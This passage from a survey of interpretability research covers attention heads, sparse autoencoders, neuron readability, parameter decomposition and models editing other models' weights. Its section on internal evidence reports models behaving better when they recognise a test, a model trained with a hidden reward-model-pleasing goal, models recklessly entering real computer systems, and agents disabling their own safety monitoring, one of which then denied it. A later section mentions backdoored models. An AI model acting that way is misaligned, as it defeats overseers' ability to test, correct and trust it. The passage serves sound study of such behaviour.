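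The result closest to a weight-level explanation came from asking a model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and others when they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from an incorrect one. Kamath and colleagues then analysed $W_{QK}$ directly, which requires only the model's weights and no autoencoder. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly a match between query and key along particular directions raises or lowers the attention score. They were mostly positive for the heads that detect a fit and mostly negative for the others.

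The method explains attention scores but not the competition between positions that softmax creates. It cannot automatically show why a head ignored other tokens. The researchers also could not establish how Haiku computes its "correct answer" features, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens. They named in-context learning as a subject for later work.

Other methods are meant to make attention itself easier to interpret. A multi-token transcoder, described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, imitates an attention layer using features that each have their own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues had tried such transcoders but found that the transcoders' errors built up across layers. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head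 compares queries and keys into a few simple parts, and the head gives a high score when a query and key align within one of them. The paper reports finding parts in language models for categories of meaning and for binding, which keeps track of what belongs with what. Gao and Gao's circuit is still the fullest account of attention during in-context learning, but it covers only small models.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

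Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later regretted its approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team says it mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the model's activations with a given number of active features. The team had no way to use improvements in that score to learn what autoencoders were good for.

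Practical tasks were more informative, and the results were often disappointing. The team predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Using features to make models forget things also worked poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that different teams found different features in the same model. A feature labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection.

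Some disagreement between maps is expected, because the training objective rewards any short list of directions that gives a good copy, and many such lists may exist. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders gave narrower features, so the number of "during" features also depends partly on how many features the researchers allowed.

This weakens the idea that features are the model's own units, but it does less harm to their use as a search tool. DeepMind's team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues likewise treat graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they test on the original model. If a second transcoder had divided "Texas" into different features, Haiku would still have answered "Sacramento" in the first experiment. Anthropic also kept developing the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents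 a preliminary version, from June, that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Internal evidence in investigations

Developers sometimes need to explain a particular model's behaviour without tracing a full circuit. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. When Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 percent of cases.

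Here steering changed the conclusion of the test. The earlier figure of zero percent described the model's behaviour when it recognised an evaluation. The 8 percent figure is only a rough estimate of its behaviour elsewhere, because the intervention only partly removed the problem and steering can have side effects, as it did in Kwon's study.

Lindsey and colleagues investigated a model whose trainers had given it a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. One known bias of these scorers favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said chocolate. Features for the scorers' biases contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features for ordinary cooking, yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to vegetables. The bias features were also active in every conversation formatted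 as an exchange between a human and an assistant, whatever its subject. Training had evidently tied the goal to this format, so a test that looked for the goal only in discussions of food would have missed how general it was.

In 2026, Anthropic had to account for incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked back that statement, according to a critic's list reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings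 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt to conceal this.

Those explanations differ in what the models had inferred about their situation. A model could issue the same commands whether it missed the signs of a real system or registered them and carried on. A probe or a plain-language description of the activations can help distinguish these cases by detecting whether the model represents its surroundings as a test, though only an intervention could show that this representation led to the commands. Anthropic's finding that the models discounted the evidence describes an error of judgment but does not identify the weights behind it.

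OpenAI reported a related failure in October 2026, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In two cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents misjudged how much the users' goal allowed them to do, though the goal itself was probably evident to a human reader. A mechanistic explanation would have to identify what in the instructions the agents represented as permission, and show that removing that representation stops the behaviour. It would also have to distinguish this from a general tendency to remove obstacles, which could produce the same actions without any mistake about permission.

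### Full explanation or useful tools

Cases like that of Sonnet 4.5 persuaded DeepMind's team to change direction. It stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chooses problems that matter for safety and have a measurable result. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, began his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the Sonnet 4.5 case. The team argues that the field's practical successes came from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete explanations remained far off. It does not say that more ambitious work should stop, but Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

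One commenter on the team's post objected that judging research by its expected impact discourages the curiosity behind most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have forecast the uses of their theories. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements. The disagreement is partly about how much understanding safety requires. One reliable signal is enough to detect when a model is treating a prompt as a likely test, but showing that the model would never misinterpret an instruction requires far more.

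Anthropic's interpretability team moved in a similar direction a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, of 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that the team was turning from full explanations of networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving tractable. Tools for such translation, which include the natural language autoencoders described earlier, already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

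### The argument that neurons are already legible

Between those two announcements, in October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued for studying neurons directly. He says the field turned from neurons to trained substitutes such as autoencoders because of a mistake, though he calls his essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata thinks it was a mistake to take neurons with several apparent meanings as evidence of superposition. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour. It also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and rounded shapes lower its activation. Other neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself",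 which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation.

He also found that architecture affects interpretability. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

For language models, his figures refer to poles. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, a gate and a second number that can be positive or negative:

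$$\text{activation}=g(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)$$

The function $g$ is close to zero when its input is well below zero. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, $w_{\text{out}}$, to the stream. If the gate gives 3 and the second reading is −2, the neuron adds $-6\,w_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron therefore has a positive pole and a negative pole, and the two can have different meanings. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and 7 percent have two related ones. He did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

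In a 2023 project, he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new figure of about 70 percent, from a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons. Comparing the two GPT-2 XL figures at least keeps the model the same, and suggests that much of the old difficulty lay in the tools.

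A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. To test sparsity, the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token. In one model with 35 billion parameters, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts chosen for each token raised prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed fell with size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. In a larger model, each neuron may be easier to read while an explanation of any one answer gets longer.

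A neuron's output may be simpler than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron makes the same contribution to both answers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

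Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than a keyword search. These results show that neurons are a usable starting point that needs no autoencoder, even if not every neuron has a single meaning.

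Nanda was less impressed by the essay. According to IBTimes UK, he called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and thought it defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. A broad enough label can cover many things, so checking whether a description predicts new activations is a better test than checking whether it sounds plausible. Tigges and colleagues include such tests. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts readable neurons would give a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to a harmful plan in combination with others.

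If Cammarata is right, a weight-level explanation becomes easier to write, since a neuron's input and output weights are already in the model file. But only the MLPs have neurons. In the birdhouse message, attention heads have to move information from the mention of a mother's birthday to the position where the reply begins, and readable neurons would not explain why those heads attend to that mention. Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weight matrices into simpler pieces, can be applied to both attention and MLPs.

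## Breaking the weights into working parts

Transcoders have their own weights, and usually many more units than the MLPs they imitate, so a researcher who finds a connection from "Texas" to "Austin" in a transcoder cannot look it up or edit it in the model's weights. A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy network with a known circuit, that cross-layer transcoders can replace several successive steps with a sum of single steps. The output still matches, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps.

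Parameter decomposition works on the model's own matrices instead. Researchers first tried it mainly on toy networks, as in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then used a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, to decompose a complete, though small, language model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, led the work.

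### Splitting one matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, the parameter subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of its row $V_c$ with the input, then writes its column $U_c$ multiplied by that number. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

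For the input $(2,0)$, the two subcomponents write $(4,4)$ and $(2,-2)$, which add up to the matrix's output, $(6,2)$. Removing the second leaves $(4,4)$. For the input $(1,1)$, removing the second subcomponent changes nothing, because its dot product with that input is zero. For $(1,-1)$, the second subcomponent supplies the entire output.

The same matrix can also be split by rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

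If the network's inputs always lie along $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, the first split is better because each input needs only one subcomponent. For the same reason, the second split is better if the inputs always lie along $(3,-1)$ or $(1,-3)$. The better decomposition therefore depends on the network's inputs, which researchers can't determine from the matrix alone.

### Four requirements and an adversary

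VPD allows more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate computations in superposition. This makes even more decompositions possible, and training narrows them down with four requirements.

The subcomponents must add up to the original matrix. VPD puts whatever they miss into a remainder, which training keeps small.

A second neural network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). Training penalises high values so that as few subcomponents as possible matter at any one token.

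The third requirement, mechanistic faithfulness, is the strictest. The model's output should stay nearly the same when the unimportant subcomponents are weakened or removed in any combination. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top,\qquad m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 to 1, depending on $r_c$. VPD can't test every combination, so it tries random values of $r_c$ and also searches for the most damaging ones. This search, called the adversary, repeatedly adjusts the values in whatever direction changes the output most.

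Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes them together would make both look unimportant. The adversary can remove just one, which shifts the score by 5, so both have to count as important.

The requirement also rules out a trivial solution. Someone could create a separate matrix for each training example that gives the right output for that example, and call all the other matrices unimportant. This would work with the others switched off, but fail as soon as the adversary switched some of them on.

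Finally, each subcomponent should be simple. A rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its dot product with the input is positive and another when it is negative. VPD therefore penalizes subcomponents that matter at many tokens, so training tends to split them up.

### Results on a small language model

The model had four layers and 67 million weights. VPD decomposed the 28 million weights outside the table of token vectors, which yielded about 10,000 subcomponents in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at a given token.

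With all the subcomponents, the model's prediction error was 2.72 nats per token, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the subcomponents that VPD rates as important raised the error to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12 percent of its training. Much of what it learned afterwards therefore depends on subcomponents that VPD rates as unimportant.

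Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by using each to replace all four MLPs. VPD raised the prediction error less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But VPD had been trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to imitate individual layers. When the training objectives matched, VPD was no longer consistently better, though its results depended less on which objective the researchers used for testing.

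VPD did have a clear advantage over transcoders when given extra capacity. Larger transcoders split their features into narrower ones, as Ameisen and colleagues found with "during", but VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents with eight times the capacity.

### One attention behaviour across several heads

A subcomponent of an attention matrix can span every head in a layer, although most circuit studies treat each head as a unit. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens. Their combined contribution to the attention score, which comes almost entirely from the weights, is highest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable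 effect.

Gao and Gao's ninety readers might also be a few computations spread over many heads. But those readers are in several layers, and each VPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so no single subcomponent could cover all of them.

In another pair of subcomponents, the query subcomponent is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", and the key subcomponent is active on "it", so the verb attends back to "it". The query subcomponent usually matters only if a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier. The pair sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

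### The princess's crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 subcomponents behind this prediction. The two strongest routes are easy to follow. On one, an early MLP extracts the female gender of "princess", and attention in the last layer carries it to "lost". On the other, the third layer's MLP detects the verb and favours a pronoun. Removing one subcomponent at the end of the first route changed the model's top prediction to "his".

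When the researchers searched without the adversary, they found only six subcomponents, almost exactly the main ones on those two routes. The table shows the probability of "her" when all the other subcomponents are removed or weakened.

| Subcomponents kept | Others removed | Others weakened at random | Others weakened by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

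The six leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions, though they do very well on the usual test, which removes everything else. In that test, they even assign "her" a higher probability than the full model does. The larger set is more faithful but harder to understand, and the researchers did not try to explain all of it.

### Editing a subcomponent by hand

The researchers also changed how the model completes emoticons such as ":)", which their introduction describes as editing "emotion predictions". They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon and replaced its column $U$ with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to write the surprised face, ":o". In the two-by-two example, this would mean replacing the column $(1,-1)$ and keeping the row, so that the subcomponent responds to the same inputs but produces a different output.

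Conventional fine-tuning, which adds small trained matrices to the model, did better than the hand edit when it had 947 examples. With ten examples, it still had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby tokens, but not on the rest of the data. The researchers say they picked this case because the model had a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons.

A later Goodfire study of the same model, *Exploration: Fine-tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, removed the model's ability to predict German by rescaling a single subcomponent. Finding the right scale took only four German tokens, compared with 32 for conventional fine-tuning, though the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. The model predicted French and Spanish almost as well as before, but it got worse at Italian. The subcomponent's label mentioned only German, and further checks suggested the label was wrong.

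### The authors' own reservations

VPD does not fully meet its strictest requirement, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still severely distort the output. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83, where zero means they are identical. After 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that are not in use, but they cannot yet say how much robustness is enough.

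They also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Their circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone.

### Using activations to choose the parts

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use the model's activations to choose among the possible decompositions. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, dates from September. It learns a set of features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each one with a subcomponent. The subcomponent is switched on only when its feature is active:

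$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$$

Here $g_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Training requires the features to reproduce the activation they describe, and $\hat y$ to match the matrix's real output, $Wx$. The result is checked at the matrix itself, so training, unlike VPD, does not have to trace errors back from the model's final output. This makes the method practical for larger models.

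The largest model they tested was Qwen-3-8B, where they decomposed only the attention output matrix of layer 17. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four texts that activate one subcomponent and a fifth that activates a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for VPD's subcomponents and 20 percent for guessing. Removing the subcomponents tied to one chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

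These comparisons suggest that VPD does not scale easily, though Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves and had to balance its several training terms against each other. A transcoder, which they show is a special case of their own formula, is a better comparison. On the Qwen matrix, the transcoder scored 60 percent on the odd-one-out test. Its edits were only 2.5 times as selective as random ones, but the two methods' own selectivity scores were almost equal, at 0.050 and 0.053. The new method's higher ratio therefore comes mostly from its random edits being less selective.

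Cao and colleagues also drop two of VPD's requirements. They do not train the subcomponents to add up to the original matrix or to withstand arbitrary ablations, because training for these had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. The subcomponents can therefore reproduce what a matrix does to typical inputs without being parts of that matrix, which was the original objection to transcoders. The method also assumes that the learned features are the right units, and a different set of features would give different subcomponents.

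Even so, the subcomponents can correspond to real mechanisms. The researchers decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents and looked among them for a known circuit that chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Removing one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head in that circuit. Other subcomponents were too broad. For example, one was for any token that follows a name, but the circuit needed one for the token after "John".

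### Training models with few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

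They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks while every part outside the circuit was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same prediction error.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends from the last position to the opening mark and copies that mark's type. The researchers could follow every step through individual weights.

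Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so the signal should weaken as the list gets longer. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Researchers could use the circuit to predict failures on new prompts, as a weight-level explanation should allow.

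In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim went further in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* and studied single weights. They set a weight to zero, collected the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For example, if removing a weight raises the prediction error by 0.0010 and restoring it under the rule leaves 0.0002 of that increase, the rule has recovered 80 percent of the weight's effect. With a good rule, restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should recover very little.

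The strictest test used text that had not been used to write the rules. By that test, 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights were interpretable in OpenAI's sparse model, 9.6 percent in another sparse model, and 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. In one neuron that detects numbers, different weights responded to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But such rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also rarely involved more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so they could not describe a weight that responds to what a user wants.

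### Circuits that are readable but wrong

A circuit can be small and easy to read without being what the model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar sparse models on children's stories and applied the same kind of search. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori then replaced it with a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95 percent accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

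In one circuit for the real task, an attention head that focused on the name in the full model instead spread its attention evenly over the prompt. Other nodes changed meaning once the rest of the model was removed. Repeated searches also found different circuits. In another task, a sentence mentioned two people of opposite sexes, and the right pronoun referred to the first. A circuit could pass by reading the first name, or by reading the second and choosing the pronoun for the opposite sex. When both people were the same sex, many of the circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81.

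Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. Drori also notes replacing missing activations with zero, where OpenAI used averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The objection is also weaker for the bracket circuit, because its prediction about long lists held in the full model. Still, the six-part explanation of "her" failed in much the same way. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition recommended choosing the ablations randomly or adversarially, as VPD does.

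### The distance to a user's goal

VPD decomposed about 1 percent as many weights as there are in Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model in which Kwon traced a user's wish. The matrix from Qwen-3-8B contains about 0.2 percent of that model's weights. The behaviours differ even more than the sizes. The reply to the birdhouse message is far longer than a quotation mark or a pronoun, each a single token, and it depends on an unstated wish rather than an explicit cue a few words earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the same problem when leogao (2025) announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the Alignment Forum, asking how the method would scale to circuits for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions".

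The most immediate barrier is the amount of computation required. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of the best models. In VPD, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, judging by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues nonetheless call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about in the LessWrong post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

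According to the same discussion, VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that are all active at every token, because it separates circuits partly by when they are in use. This limit matters for chatbots because some of the mechanisms for serving a user may be active at every token. The hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues studied, for example, was active throughout every conversation between a human and an assistant.

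Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so researchers cannot use sparsity alone to decide which parts are right. The lack of a unique decomposition is less serious than it looks, because two different ones could both pass if researchers judge them by prediction and intervention, as Williams and colleagues propose.

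The main barrier is a lack of theory. Cao and colleagues reduced the computation needed for decomposition by dropping requirements that Bushnaq and colleagues consider essential. Researchers have no theory for deciding which group is right, or which ablations an explanation must hold up under before its parts count as the model's own. With more computing power, they could decompose a larger model, but they still couldn't tell whether the parts they found were the ones it uses to respond to a user's goal.

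## Using one language model to read and edit another's weights

Researchers who split a network's weights into parts, sometimes thousands of them, still have to work out what each part does. A language model might do some of this work. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to explain what they did, repair them or write new ones. They call this weight-space programming. The model doing the work, known as the editor, must choose which numbers to change without computing gradients or running a training loop.

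Experiments differ in what else the editor may do. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, a critical review (Honnibal, 2026), lists what Astra had available in each experiment. The table shows most of these experiments.

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | The raw numbers | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | The raw numbers | 3 of 3 |
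| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | The raw numbers and a record of one failure | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Name the language a small transformer writes | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Pick out a sycophantic Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| The same | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | Python and 50 runs of the model | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

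Honnibal objects that the MIT summary makes different techniques look like one. The only networks on which Astra worked from the raw numbers alone were very small, and it used Python on every language model. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that some of the claims rest on only three or four correct answers.

### Reading the first and last layers

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reproduced the game result, with Astra naming the game correctly 12 times out of 12. When they shuffled the numbers within each matrix, Astra did no better than guessing, so it had been reading the weights.

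Most of what it read was in the first layer. All the games use a 10 by 10 grid, and the prompt identifies the kind of object each set of inputs stands for, so each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and kind of object. Where an object never appeared, the weights for those squares stay at their small starting values, so a plot of the weights' sizes is close to a map of the board. People can spot the paddle in Breakout on such a plot.

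Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on new games. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. It could tell where things were but mostly missed what the actions did.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. One had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small pictures in ten classes. Opus identified the dataset with 90 percent confidence and found a pattern in the output weights that separates vehicles from animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions. Opus still found the two groups, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order,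 so every name it gave was wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier for one trained on animal photos, and gave the label "frog" to an output favoured by a feature that responds most to trees.

Ahmed concludes that Opus was doing local arithmetic and filling in the meaning from datasets it knew. The study used one model, mostly with single runs, and did not test editing. But both this study and the replication found that current models read the outer layers far better than the computation between them. In Kwon's study, the signal for a user's wish built up over the middle layers, where this kind of reading is weakest.

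### The sycophantic model

Sycophancy is the only behaviour in the MIT experiments that concerns how a model treats its user. Astra had to tell which of two versions of Gemma 3 was sycophantic. It failed when it could analyse the weights with Python but not run the models. It was right three times out of three when it could run them on up to 16 texts and see the attention patterns, but not the replies. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so the success is weaker evidence than it sounds.

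The weights and the text together determine every attention pattern, so Astra could in principle have calculated the patterns it saw. In practice, it could not work out the other model's behaviour from the weights without seeing how that model processed a text.

Goworek and colleagues found a similar limit when Astra read weights as plain text, without running any code. They trained small language models to write gibberish after a particular keyword, and asked Astra to tell each one from a clean model. It succeeded in all ten runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training. When they came only at the end, it succeeded in seven of ten, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Astra never found the keyword or described the gibberish. Its best clue was that some rare tokens had trained vectors in one model and apparently untouched ones in the other.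 One can infer from this that the training was unusual, but not what it did.

### Repairing a model that repeats itself

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model that can reason at length before it answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, it often repeated the same lines until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra changed 131,072 of its weights (0.016 percent of the total), the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93 to 33.1 percent, and the score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

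Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that Qwen's residual stream shifts in a consistent direction when the model is looping. The edit makes two layers push the other way. Let $W$ be the output matrix of an MLP, $a$ the activations of its neurons, $d$ the loop direction and $v$ a list of how much each neuron counts. An edit of this kind has the form

$$W'=W-d\,v^\top,\qquad W'a=Wa-(v\cdot a)\,d$$

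The layer subtracts $3d$ from its original output if $v\cdot a$ is 3, and its output is unchanged if $v\cdot a$ is 0.

*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026), written for a group at UC San Diego, points out that this edit is steering, except that its strength depends on the current activations and the change is stored in the weights. The MIT prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem, but Astra worked out how to find the direction by comparing short invented texts with and without repetition. This worked substantially better than using Qwen's real answers.

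Astra's edit removed an obstacle to a maths ability that Qwen already had, and there is no sign that it added a new one. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited Qwen scores 44 to 52 percent with its long reasoning switched off. Gemma 3, which rarely loops, went from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent after Astra's edits.

### Writing a task into the weights

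In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked editors to replace the demonstrations in a prompt with a change to the weights. The editors worked on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights. The six tasks were antonyms, capital cities, the past tense, English-to-French translation, doubling a number and adding seven to a number.

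Each editor got 16 worked examples and the exact format of the test, in which the query follows "Input:" and the answer should follow "Output:". It could read and overwrite any of the model's weights, and could run the model up to 50 times, on up to 64 texts each time. The researchers told the editors nothing about in-context learning or task vectors.

The unedited model was right 0.3 percent of the time without demonstrations and 89.3 percent of the time with all 16 in the prompt. Without demonstrations, it usually copied the input. The table shows how the edited models did with only the query in the prompt.

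| Editor | Finished runs, out of 18 | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Median number of weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4,358,075 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |

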